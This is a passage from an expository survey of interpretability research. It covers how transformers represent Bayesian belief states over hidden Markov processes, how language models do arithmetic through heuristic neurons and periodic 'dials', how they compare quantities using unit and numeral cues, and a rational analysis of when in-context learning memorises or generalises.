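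Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on five such processes. They merged the five outputs at each step into one of 432 tokens, whose labels did not show that each token combined several outputs. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, close to the ten needed to represent separate beliefs about each process. The different processes occupied nearly perpendicular directions. Networks four times as wide, which had enough dimensions to represent the whole joint belief, gave similar results.

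The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. A token now carries information about either all five processes or none of them, and the observer can't tell which. This links the beliefs about the five processes, so tracking them separately gives worse predictions than tracking them jointly. Even so, the networks reduced their activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed near ten when the noise was low, but under high noise they later expanded into more dimensions and their predictions improved.

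Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, in *Beliefs in Feedback*, extended this to agents that influence each other. Their agents are simple random machines, not language models. Each has a hidden state, receives the other's last output and produces an output in response. The researchers proved that an observer who sees everything the two agents exchange can track each agent's hidden state separately without losing information, even though each keeps affecting the other. Linear probes recovered the observer's beliefs about both agents from transformers trained on the exchanges, with an R-squared of at least 0.992.

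Separate beliefs take fewer numbers to represent than a joint belief, and the difference grows with the number of agents. In a ring of five agents passing messages, separate beliefs take at most 40 numbers, while a joint belief takes 59,048. For rings of three to five agents, the number of dimensions the networks used was within one of the number required for separate beliefs.

The reduction in dimensions can disappear when the observer sees less. When Ehrlich and colleagues hid one agent's outputs in a different pair, the ideal observer could no longer separate the two beliefs and needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8. In all ten comparisons, networks trained on the reduced data used more dimensions than networks trained on all the data, with averages of about 27 and 16. The difference was clear only when the researchers counted the dimensions needed for at least 95% of the variation.

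### Replacing one belief

A high R-squared is weaker evidence here than it seems. When Ehrlich and colleagues swapped the two agents' roles, probes reached an R-squared of at least 0.83 on an untrained network with random weights. The sequences had only eight tokens, and a random network probably preserves enough information about them for a probe to recover much of the belief. Shuffling the labels doesn't reveal this problem, because it destroys the real relation between the tokens and the beliefs.

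The researchers therefore tried belief patching. They took the belief about one agent from another sequence, wrote it into the network's activations in place of the current one, and left the belief about the other agent alone. They then calculated which prediction an ideal observer would make with this mixture of beliefs, and measured how far the edit moved the network toward it:

gap closed = 1 − (distance from edited output to target / distance from unedited output to target)

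The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. In the main experiment, the edits closed about 98% of the gap. Partial edits produced intermediate predictions, as expected if the network converts beliefs into probabilities by a general rule.

Patching failed for pairs that included a two-state process called the simple nonunifilar source. This process outputs a 1 only when it resets to its starting state, so an observer knows its state exactly after a 1 but not after a 0. With the agents in one order, editing the two beliefs closed 74% and 90% of the gap. In the other order, editing the belief for this process closed 69%, but editing the belief for its partner gave −41%, meaning the edit moved the output farther from the target. A more careful edit, which avoided the directions that encode the other agent, raised this figure only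 to 14%. The cause is unknown.

The success of the edits also depended on how the researchers chose the directions to change. They had to fit a map from beliefs to activations rather than reverse the probes, because some probes had found small variations that correlated with the belief but had little effect on the output. They made the edits after the last layer, just before the network converts its activations into predictions. The results therefore show that the final step uses the beliefs, but they don't test whether earlier layers use one belief to compute the next.

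### Is the wiring resource-rational?

Constrained belief updating looks like a good example of resource rationality. Piotrowski and colleagues took the constraint from the design of attention and used it to derive predictions that could have been false. Their account therefore avoids the usual complaint that an analyst can make any behaviour look rational by choosing the constraints afterwards.

To show that a system makes the best use of its resources, we must compare that use with the alternatives, and nobody has shown that adding up corrections is the best first step an attention layer could take. The trained networks also come close to the ideal predictions, so they give up little accuracy to save computation. It is safer to say that they reach nearly the ideal answer by a method their architecture allows. In Marr's terms, the theory of the task stays the same and the hardware limits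 the choice of algorithm.

The noisy version of the five-process experiment comes closer to a real trade-off, because the networks did worse for a while and used fewer dimensions. Yet the training procedure did not penalise extra dimensions, and the wider networks had plenty to spare, so using fewer of them doesn't count as making good use of a limited resource. The 2026 paper by Shai and colleagues attributes the result to an inductive bias, a tendency of training to find separate beliefs before more complicated ones. A defender of resource rationality could reply that training time was the scarce resource, but would then have to show that learning separate beliefs first improves the predictions faster than any other order.

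One objection is that the experiments show only that small networks can learn small problems. For the main pair of agents in *Beliefs in Feedback*, there are 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, possible eight-token sequences. Training used 1.25 billion sequences, more than 700 for each possible one. Fresh test sequences of the same length are therefore not off-distribution, and success on them doesn't show that the network would handle anything new.

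The objection is weaker against the five-process experiment. Its 432 tokens allow more than 10²¹ sequences of length eight, so training can have included only a tiny fraction of them, and the network must have learned something that applies to new combinations. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) adds some evidence from longer inputs. The uncertainty of its small transformer stayed close to that of the exact calculation on sequences 1.5 and 2.5 times as long as those in training.

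### Beliefs or a window of recent tokens

A much simpler rule may also pass a test on longer sequences. Someone in the windowless office who remembers only the last three days would always put the probability of a wet day at 0.862 after seeing three umbrellas. The ideal figure depends on what came before those three days, but it ranges only from 0.816, after a long run of days without umbrellas, to 0.872, after a long run with them. The three-day heuristic is therefore never off by more than 0.05 in this situation.

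In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) found a rule of this kind in a one-layer transformer trained on a single three-state process. The transformer's attention fell mostly on recent tokens. The weights that turned its activations into predictions nearly matched those of the best linear predictor based on the last eight tokens.

Such a predictor adds up a separate contribution from each recent token, so it works much like the sum of corrections without its oldest terms. As with OthelloGPT, the computation is both a heuristic, because it ignores older tokens, and a close approximation to the ideal belief. Knowing about the window, we can look for errors in processes where a token from long ago still matters. A process whose states almost never change would be a good test if each token provided little evidence about the state, because the observer would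 then have to combine evidence from a long history.

A window of recent tokens nearly determines the ideal belief, so a probe may recover that belief from a network that uses only those tokens. Recovering the belief therefore doesn't establish that the network uses the whole sequence.

### Language models given artificial sequences

Large language models are trained on ordinary text, but they can learn the pattern of a hidden Markov model from a prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models prompts of 20,000 letters, such as "F Q V F Q", generated by 40 processes. The models had to work out both the process and its current state. By the last 5,000 letters their predictions had settled, and linear probes recovered the ideal observer's beliefs with peak R-squared values between 0.83 and 0.99.

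The models could have made their predictions without such beliefs. On the four processes the researchers examined most closely, Qwen3.5-9B was as accurate as a predictor using only the last 4 to 11 letters. Probes also did surprisingly well on sequences in which each letter was independent of the others or depended only on the one before. But after enough letters, the probes usually did better on sequences from the real process. In two of the four families of processes, the activations also contained more information about the beliefs than the next-letter probabilities could explain.

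When Balcells and colleagues wrote a different belief into the last ten positions, the output moved toward the prediction that this belief implied. Writing in a random belief did not have this effect. But a belief includes the information needed to predict the next letter, so the edit may have worked only by changing that part. They also tried edits that changed the belief without changing the next-letter probabilities. These affected later layers, but it is still unclear whether they affect predictions further ahead. Another limitation is that the researchers selected the processes for their low randomness and distinctive belief patterns.

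Dai and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion from a similar task. They compared 12 language models with several known algorithms on 75 hidden Markov models. The language models' predictions approached the ideal ones as the prompts grew longer, but no algorithm matched the language models on every process and at every prompt length. Their interventions showed that early layers contained relevant information that later layers bypassed. The two studies are compatible, because different procedures can produce nearly the same belief.

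Beliefs may also have a shape that a linear probe or edit misses. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B numbers drawn from a normal distribution. As the average of the numbers varied, the model's activations moved along a curve. The researchers tried to shift the model's predictions from an average of 300 to one of 500 by moving the activations in a straight line toward those for 700. The average changed as intended, but the predictions became far too spread out. Following the curve kept the spread much closer to the right value.

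### Looking for beliefs about ordinary text

Nobody has a list of the hidden states behind English, so there is usually no ideal belief to compare with a model trained on it. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, avoided this problem by adding a hidden state to the text. A language model, Gemma-2-2B, wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions at each token. The active direction followed a hidden Markov model whose eight states form a ring, staying the same for about 20 tokens on average before moving to a neighbour. Because Jerpelea knew how each direction changed Gemma's word probabilities, Jerpelea could calculate the ideal belief about which direction was active.

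A new transformer with 110 million weights was trained on these documents alone. A probe recovered the ideal beliefs from its activations with an R-squared of 0.49. The probe's top prediction was the true state 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for random guessing.

Most of this success did not depend on learning how the states change. Jerpelea trained another model on text in which the direction jumped to any of the other seven states with equal probability. On the ring documents, its R-squared was 0.41, which is 0.08 lower than the first model's. That difference is the better estimate of what the first model had learned about the ring. If this explanation is right, the difference should disappear before the first change of state in each document, where knowing the ring doesn't help, and it did.

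In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched an existing model, Gemma-2-9B, for geometric representations of beliefs, without planting any first. Levinson used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Levinson looked for groups of features whose combined activity formed a triangle or a pyramid, as beliefs about three or four states would, and chose 13 candidate groups.

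A group of unrelated features can form a triangle by accident, so Levinson tested whether position within the triangle predicted the next token better than the best single feature did. Five of the 13 candidate groups passed this test near the corners, in the interior or both, and none of three random groups did. Steering, or pushing the activations toward a corner, also changed the text as expected in only one of these five. That group seems to track whether a passage is in the first, second or third person. Its steering score was 0.42, not far above the 0.36 of the best random group, and an evaluating model could not reliably recognise a meaning for one of its three corners.

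Levinson rightly calls this evidence preliminary. Even a clear triangle would show only that the model mixes three possibilities. To show that it mixes them as an ideal observer would, researchers would need to know how likely each possibility really was at every point in the text.

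## Heuristics found inside models: arithmetic and comparing quantities

In arithmetic, researchers can compare a network with both a known answer and a known algorithm. Everyone agrees that 226 − 68 is 158, whereas nobody knows exactly what an ideal reader of English should believe after each word. Children also learn a procedure at school that solves every such subtraction problem one digit at a time.

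### Locating the calculation

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four language models, mainly Llama3-8B, on bare problems such as "226 − 68 =". Each number was small enough to be a single token, and the models had to produce the whole answer at once, with no written working.

They used activation patching to find out which parts of the network mattered, replacing the output of one attention head or MLP layer at a time with its output on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". A part mattered if the swap made the original answer, 158, less probable and 38 more probable. Most attention heads made little difference. A few copied the two numbers and the operator to the final position, where the MLPs from layer 16 onward produced the answer.

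The researchers then checked whether these parts, which they call a circuit, were enough. They replaced the output of everything else with its average over all the arithmetic problems and calculated

faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (full model − nothing)

Each term is the model's score for the right answer divided by its highest score for any token. "Nothing" is the result when every part produces only its average output. The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 over addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It stayed high with only about 200 neurons kept in each of the later MLP layers, roughly 1.5% of the total.

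### What the neurons respond to

Nikankin and colleagues plotted each important neuron's activity for every pair of numbers, and many plots showed simple patterns. One neuron in layer 24 was active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons responded to remainders, such as whether a number was even, or to digit patterns, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place. Some were active when the two numbers were equal, which in subtraction favours the answer 0. Neurons that responded to only one of the two numbers often didn't favour particular answers and seemed to supply information to later layers.

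A program compared each neuron with a list of such rules and assigned it any rule that covered more than about 60% of the problems that activated the neuron most. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation matched at least one rule.

No single rule can produce the answer, but their effects add up. A model gives every token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose four rules apply to 226 − 68, and each adds 1 to the logit of every answer it allows:

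| Answer | Between 150 and 180 | Between 130 and 160 | Even | Remainder 3 when divided by 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 153 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 160 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Only 158 gets all four points. Its one-point lead makes it about 2.7 times as probable as each of the others, and more rules would widen the gap.

If the model works this way, deleting the neurons for one rule should mainly reduce accuracy on the problems that rule covers. When Nikankin and colleagues tried this, accuracy on those problems fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other problems. The model still solved most of the covered problems, partly because other rules also favoured the right answer. In the table, deleting the rule for even numbers leaves 158 tied with 153, but another rule for answers ending in 8 would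 break the tie.

In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer that belonged to many of the rules that applied to a particular problem reduced accuracy almost to zero. Removing the same number of other important neurons did much less damage.

The rules were less useful for explaining mistakes. The researchers compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B solved with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more applicable neurons on average, and those neurons' combined support for the right answer was only slightly weaker. Someone who knew all the rules would still struggle to predict which problems the model would get wrong.

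Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models neither use a robust algorithm nor memorise every answer, but rely on a bag of heuristics.

### Digits, dials and parallel paths

Other researchers have found more order in how language models add. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds. They assigned a neuron to the units circuit if its activity reliably reflected which units digits the model was adding. They then ran a model on 347 + 231, which is 578, but replaced the units circuit's activity with its activity from 261 + 512, which is 773. If the circuit controls only the last digit, the model should now answer 573.

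In Llama3-8B, such swaps produced exactly the expected mixture in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the larger Llama3-70B, they did so in 15% to 34% of additions. About 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer belonged to one of these circuits, which makes the circuits much less selective than the set of 200 neurons per layer that Nikankin and colleagues needed.

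Most of the test problems involved no carrying. When the researchers copied in the units activity from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12, the model favoured 572 over 582. It changed the last digit without carrying the 1, so some other part of the network probably handles carrying. Researchers have not found that part, so the known digit circuits are not a complete procedure for addition.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe something more like a set of dials. They found that three language models represent a number a by its position on a line and on four circles:

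a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The circle with T = 10 works like a clock face with ten hours, so it shows the last digit. Adding two numbers means adding their angles. On this dial, 6 is at 216 degrees and 8 is at 288 degrees. Their sum is 504 degrees, which is one full turn plus 144 degrees, the position of 4. A network could calculate the new position from the old ones with a standard identity:

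cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y

Replacing a number's activations with this nine-value description worked nearly as well as using the activations themselves. The researchers also described the input to each of GPT-J's most important neurons with similar periodic formulas, and substituting these formulas for the real inputs kept about 75% of the performance. They could not isolate the step that combines the dials, and they acknowledge that a model may also use other methods.

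In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported a third arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which one path estimates the size of a sum and another works out its last digit. One feature on the second path responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and makes answers ending in 5 more likely. If the first path narrows 36 + 59 to between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range ending in 5. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one with a given last digit, so the two paths together give the right answer if the estimate is close enough.

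### A substitute for an algorithm, or its parts?

These accounts can be reconciled. In the table for 226 − 68, an even answer with remainder 3 when divided by 5 must end in 8. The two remainder rules correspond to positions on the dials for 2 and 5, and together they determine the last digit, as Anthropic's last-digit path does. The range rules give the approximate size of the answer, as the rough estimate does. A researcher who examined these neurons one at a time would find four heuristics, but might find a procedure by examining them together.

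Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristic neurons may be fragments of digit circuits. In a small, informal check of 20 neurons per circuit in each of ten layers, they found a neuron for even answers in the units circuit and one for answers from 900 to 999 in the hundreds circuit. Some rules don't fit this suggestion, such as whether an answer lies between 150 and 180, which depends on more than one digit. Nikankin and colleagues also found rules based on remainders after division by 7, 11 and 13, which match neither a digit nor any of the dials. Some of these labels may fit only loosely, since a rule only had to cover about 60% of a neuron's top problems.

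The best evidence that some neurons are parts of an algorithm comes from calendar questions. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, although it represents the months in a circle and might have found the answer by moving around it. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from month questions into ordinary addition problems, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time. It never answered with a month.

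The same 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons, do the addition for ordinary numbers, months, weekdays and hours. They form separate clusters, one for each dial, and a number's position on a dial is its remainder after division by the dial's size. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* works through 6 + 8. On the dial for 2, both numbers are at 0, so the sum is at 0. On the dial for 5, they are at 1 and 3, so the sum is at 4, and it is also at 4 on the dial for 10. The larger dials distinguish 14 from the other numbers that fit these positions.

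The procedure also helps to explain the model's mistakes. On questions with short intervals, most errors occur when the answer runs past the end of the cycle, such as two months after December. Feucht and colleagues took activations from month questions that the model had answered wrongly, copied them into addition problems, and recovered the correct sum 63% of the time. When asked which month is twenty months after October, for example, the model often calculates 30 correctly but fails to convert it to June.

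Goodfire calls its own explanation "compelling, but incomplete". To change the model's answers by adjusting the dials, the researchers had to strengthen the signals tenfold, which suggests that later layers also use other information. The explanation also covers only addition, whereas the evidence for the bag of heuristics covers all four operations.

For addition in Llama, the remainder neurons are probably better described as parts of a procedure than as a substitute for one, because a rule about even and odd numbers applies to every sum, unlike OthelloGPT's rules for single places on the board. It is less clear whether the range neurons form a similar system. If they do, the model should handle any sum within the range they cover. If they are separate rules learned for common cases, they may fail together on particular sums.

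The answer may also depend on how a model tokenizes numbers. Nikankin and colleagues point out that people's algorithms require separate digits, while the models they studied receive a number such as 226 as a single token. Baeumel and colleagues also examined Gemma 2 9B, which reads and writes numbers one digit at a time. When producing the first digit of a three-digit answer, it had a large hundreds circuit and no units circuit. The last digit isn't needed yet because the model can compute it in a later step.

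### The same neurons for symbols, words and code

A general procedure should work however someone writes the problem. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave Llama models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. Performance varied widely by format. Llama-3-8B, for example, got 97% of multiplications right in code, 75% in symbols and 65% in word problems.

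The researchers found the most important neurons for each format and kept those that appeared in all three lists. For addition and subtraction, these shared neurons could produce nearly all of the later MLP layers' effect. When the model solved a problem in one format but not in another, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

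Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share one circuit and that failures come from that circuit's state of activity. The first claim is better supported than the second. Late neurons in a successful run already carry much of the finished answer, so copying their activity into a failed run may supply the answer without correcting the original mistake. That mistake could have occurred earlier, for example when the model picked out the numbers from a story.

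The neurons' rules changed more across formats than the set of neurons did. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly the same rule types in all three formats (54% for addition and 20% for multiplication). This is a strict test, because a neuron can have several rule types and any change counts as a mismatch. Between any two formats, the overlap in rule types averaged 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Still, if each neuron stored one fixed rule, its rule type should be the same whether the problem appears in symbols or in a story.

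### 110 cm or 1.2 m?

Each of these studies of arithmetic mainly developed one explanation. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) wrote down several explanations in advance and compared how well each predicted the same behaviour.

They asked models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" Call the two numerals r1 and r2, and let s1 and s2 be the sizes of their units in metres. The correct answer depends on the sign of the margin:

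margin = (log r1 − log r2) + (log s1 − log s2)

In base-10 logarithms, the numeral difference is 2.04 − 0.08 = 1.96, which counts towards 110 cm, and the unit difference is −2 − 0 = −2, which counts towards 1.2 m. The margin is their sum, about −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer.

Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, was almost always right when one length was more than ten times the other. It was right only 75% to 79% of the time when the margin was between −0.2 and 0.2, which means the longer length was at most about 1.6 times the shorter. The researchers measured the strength of its preference by comparing the probabilities it gave to the two answers. They then tried to predict this preference with linear regressions, each of which used a different set of information. The table gives R-squared for metric lengths:

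| Information used to predict the preference | All comparisons | Near the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| True margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both lengths on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Exact numeral and unit differences | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only the signs of those differences | 0.817 | 0.763 |

The last row uses only which numeral is larger and which unit is larger. Both comparisons give the same result for "110 cm or 1.2 m" and "130 cm or 1.2 m", although the correct answers differ. Coarse information like this predicts the model's preferences better than the exact difference does, most clearly where the model makes most of its mistakes.

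The regression favours the signs in one respect, because it fits a straight line to the true margin. The margin is close to zero near the boundary, so the line must predict nearly the same preference for every pair there, even if the model's preference jumps as the margin crosses zero. Sasaki and colleagues checked this with more flexible methods. An S-shaped curve raised the margin's score over all comparisons to 0.827, slightly above the 0.816 for the numeral and unit differences. Near the boundary, the margin still scored only 0.091, compared with 0.731 for the differences. With small neural networks, the scores near the boundary were 0.356 for the margin and 0.736 for the differences.

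The cues therefore still have an advantage in a fairer comparison, but it is smaller than the first table suggests. If a model converted both quantities to the same unit and judged only the difference, two pairs with the same margin should produce the same preference. Qwen3-4B-Base's preference also depends on how the margin is divided between numerals and units.

The two signs can't be the whole explanation either. When two lengths are close but have different units, the cues almost always conflict. A weighted sum of two signs then always follows the cue with the larger weight, much as take-the-best would. That cue should be right only about half the time near the boundary, yet the model did much better. Some of the test pairs may have used the same unit, where comparing the numerals gives the right answer. Otherwise, the model must also be using finer information than the two signs. Testing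 only pairs with different units would help settle this.

Results for other units also suggest that the cues are not always so coarse. For a mix of metric and imperial lengths, the signs predicted preferences less well (0.703) than the true margin did (0.777). This may be because some of these units are close in size. A metre is only about 9% longer than a yard, so knowing which unit is larger helps little. A richer set of cues that also recorded the rough size of each difference scored 0.851 overall and 0.303 near the boundary.

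### What the interventions add

Sasaki and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the two differences. They used distributed alignment search, a method that learns which directions in a network's activations to swap so that the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. For example, if they copy the numeral difference (2.4) from "500 cm or 2 cm" and the unit difference (−3) from "3 mm or 8 m", the sum is −0.6, so a model that uses these differences should choose the second quantity.

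In a version of the test that used the same examples for every hypothesis, Qwen3-4B-Base made the predicted choice 89% of the time. Swapping representations of the two complete lengths worked 81% of the time, and chance was 50%. Deliberately mismatching the differences and the directions reduced the results to about chance.

This is good evidence that the network handles numerals and units separately, but it isn't evidence that it handles them crudely. The hypothesis under test adds the two exact differences, and this gives the correct answer every time:

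(log r1 − log r2) + (log s1 − log s2) = (log r1 + log s1) − (log r2 + log s2)

The left side compares numerals with numerals and units with units, while the right side calculates each length before comparing them. A network that calculated the left side perfectly would pass the intervention test and never make a mistake. The regressions provide the evidence that the cues are coarse.

Researchers could test coarseness directly with an intervention that keeps the unit difference at −2 and changes the numeral difference from 1.96 to 2.03, as if 130 cm had replaced 110 cm. The answer would change if the model calculates exactly, but not if it follows a rule based on the signs of the two differences.

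Sasaki and colleagues call a cue a heuristic if relying on it alone sometimes gives the wrong answer. The exact numeral difference is a heuristic by this definition, even though adding the exact unit difference to it gives a perfect rule. A model that combines such heuristics could therefore still be using a general algorithm, and the researchers accept that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model.

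The researchers also tested only the explanations they thought to include, so they may have missed a better one. They did rule out some simpler explanations. Cues based on the first digit or the number of digits scored at most 0.186 near the boundary, even when the regression also used the unit difference.

The tested models were open, had between 4 billion and 32 billion weights, and had to answer immediately. Models may use a different method when they can reason in writing. When a version of Qwen3-4B trained to reason was asked to compare 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, it converted the centimetres to 45.97 mm and then chose correctly. On an easy pair, it also converted the units, but remarked that one length was "way larger" than the other. These are selected examples, so they don't establish how often the reasoning model relies on conversion or whether its written steps determine its answer.

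## Why training produces a general rule, a memorised one or a mixture

Llama's remainder neurons help with any sum, while some of OthelloGPT's neurons apply to a single place on the board. Researchers study why training leads to one kind of rule or the other by building small problems that a network can solve in two known ways. They can then track which solution the network follows during training and try to predict when it will switch.

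### Two ideal answers to one training set

Suppose a game uses two urns. One contains 80% red balls and the other 20%, and the rest are blue. In each round the host secretly picks an urn and draws balls from it, putting each one back. A network receives the colours drawn so far and must output the probability that the next ball is red.

The network could learn what is in the two urns. It would then use Bayes' rule to work out how likely each urn is, which gives it a belief state, and average their contents:

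chance of red = P(first urn | draws) × 0.8 + P(second urn | draws) × 0.2

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, call this the memorising predictor. No other method does better on the urns used in training. But the network could also ignore those particular urns and assume that every mixture of red and blue is equally likely at the start. The best prediction is then

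chance of red = (red balls so far + 1) / (all balls so far + 2)

This is the generalising predictor, and no other method does better when the host brings a new, randomly filled urn to every round.

If the host draws four red balls and one blue from the first urn, which is 80% red, the memorising predictor gives red a 79% chance and the generalising predictor gives it 71%. But if the host brings in a new urn that is 60% red, and 60 of the first 100 draws are red, the generalising predictor gives red a 60% chance. The memorising predictor gives it 80%, because it assigns almost all its probability to the first urn, and more draws will not correct this.

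Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers on a larger version of this game, with at least eight kinds of ball and between 4 and 4,096 urns, and on two other tasks, linear regression and classification. In linear regression, each sequence contains inputs paired with outputs, which are calculated from the inputs using a hidden set of weights, with some noise. The memorising predictor averages the sets of weights from training, counting those that fit the pairs better more heavily. The generalising predictor estimates new weights from the pairs by ridge regression. In classification, each sequence contains noisy labelled items, then an unlabelled noisy copy of one of them. The memorising predictor recalls the labels of similar items from training and ignores the rest of the sequence, while the generalising predictor copies labels from similar items in the sequence.

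In-context learning means that a model adapts to examples in its input without changing its weights. Both predictors in the urn game do this, but only the generalising one works on urns that were not in the training data.

It is odd that networks learn the generalising predictor at all, because they train only on the familiar tasks. On those tasks, the memorising predictor nearly always has the lower loss, meaning that it gives the correct answers higher probabilities. Yet in 2023 Allan Raventós and colleagues found that transformers trained on enough different regression tasks behaved like the generalising predictor. That year Aaditya Singh and colleagues also showed that the ability to handle new tasks can appear early in training and later vanish, an effect called transient generalisation. Wurgaft and colleagues reproduced both findings in all three of their tasks.

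### Loss against complexity

Their explanation is a rational analysis with two assumptions about how networks learn. They treat the network's output as a weighted average:

network's prediction = p × memorising prediction + (1 − p) × generalising prediction

The weight p is the probability that a Bayesian learner would assign to the memorising predictor after the same training. By Bayes' rule, the odds in its favour after training are the odds before training multiplied by how much better it predicted the training data. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition.

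A predictor's loss on a sequence is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to what was observed. So if the memorising predictor's average loss is lower by ΔL, n sequences add n × ΔL to the log-odds in its favour.

Networks learn less from each sequence than an ideal learner would. After N training steps, the gap between their loss and its final value is typically proportional to 1/N^α. The sum of these gaps over N steps grows as N^(1−α), so Wurgaft and colleagues replace n with γ × N^(1−α), where γ is a constant.

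The odds before training reflect an inductive bias toward simple solutions. In the standard theory, every extra bit in the shortest program for a predictor halves its prior probability. Wurgaft and colleagues raise the program's length to a power β, to allow for the difference between what is complex for a computer and what is complex for a transformer. Putting the two parts together gives

log-odds of memorising = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − extra complexity of memorising

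Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 1, the loss advantage ΔL is 0.1 and the complexity term is 10. The log-odds are then 0.1 × √N − 10.

| Training steps | Loss term | Complexity term | Log-odds | Weight on memorising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 5 | 10 | −5 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 22,500 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 99.3% |

Early on, the network behaves almost exactly like the generalising predictor because it is simpler. The evidence for memorising keeps growing while the complexity term stays the same, so the memorising predictor overtakes at 10,000 steps. Either doubling the complexity term to 20 or halving the loss advantage moves the crossover to 40,000 steps.

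Adding more urns delays the crossover from generalising to memorising in two ways. The memorising predictor has a longer list to store, and the list improves its predictions less, because thousands of random urns cover the possibilities so well that the memorising and generalising predictors nearly agree. The formula therefore implies that the crossover time grows faster than the number of urns. Wurgaft and colleagues confirmed this in the urn game, although the two longest runs took longer to cross over than the formula predicted. If memorising barely reduces the loss, a network may keep generalising throughout any practical length of training.

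### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues estimated the formula's three free parameters, α, β and γ, separately for each of 72 combinations of task and settings, such as sequence length and network size. Each combination included 11 training runs with different numbers of tasks. They fitted the parameters on 80% of the pairings of training time and number of tasks and kept the rest for testing.

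The predictions closely matched the transformers' outputs, although the researchers never looked at the networks' weights. On average, R-squared was 0.97 in regression, agreement was 0.92 in classification, and the rank correlation was 0.97 in the urn game.

Each parameter turned out to be necessary. Without α, for instance, the formula predicts memorisation much earlier than it occurs. In the example above, a learner that made full use of every step would cross over after 100 steps instead of 10,000. So if these networks are approximately Bayesian, they discard most of the evidence they receive.

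Networks with wider MLP layers memorised more, and the fitted value of β fell exponentially as width increased. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that larger networks may penalise complexity less. This is plausible, but they obtained β from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. A better test would be to predict β for an untested width and then train a network of that width.

The measure of complexity is the weakest part of the account. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest possible program, so the researchers compressed each predictor's code and stored data with four standard compression programs and took the smallest result. This method failed in three of the classification settings, where the networks memorised when there were few items even though the two predictors' compressed files were about the same size. The researchers multiplied the size of the generalising predictor's code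 by five in those settings, and the formula then fitted well. Critics of rational explanations object to this kind of adjustment.

The formula also doesn't cover the earliest part of training, when a network resembles neither predictor. It implies that networks will eventually memorise completely, but some stopped partway when trained with a constant learning rate. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks in which only two predictors matter and fitted the formula only to sequences from the training tasks. Their networks were also small, and ordinary text surely allows more than two strategies.

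### Bayesian for which urns?

Raventós and colleagues called the generalising solution "non-Bayesian" because it is not the best predictor for the tasks in the training data. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the useful question is under what assumptions a network's behaviour is Bayesian.

After 2,500 steps, the network in the table falls short of the ideal if it will face only the training urns, since it has barely begun to use what it could know about them. If it will face new urns, it is almost ideal. By a third standard, which penalises complexity and gives the evidence less weight, it is doing what it should in either case. All three verdicts are about the same behaviour. They differ because they are based on different distributions of urns or different weights for complexity and evidence, so nobody can say whether the network is Bayesian without specifying both the distribution and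 the weights.

By 22,500 steps the network has moved closer to the ideal for the training urns and further from the ideal for new ones. Someone watching only the training loss would see steady improvement while the network was losing its ability to handle new urns.

### Two competing mechanisms, or one unfinished one?

The weighted average describes a network's outputs, but the network may not contain a separate part for each predictor. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) argue that the generalising solution in linear regression is roughly an unfinished version of the memorising one.

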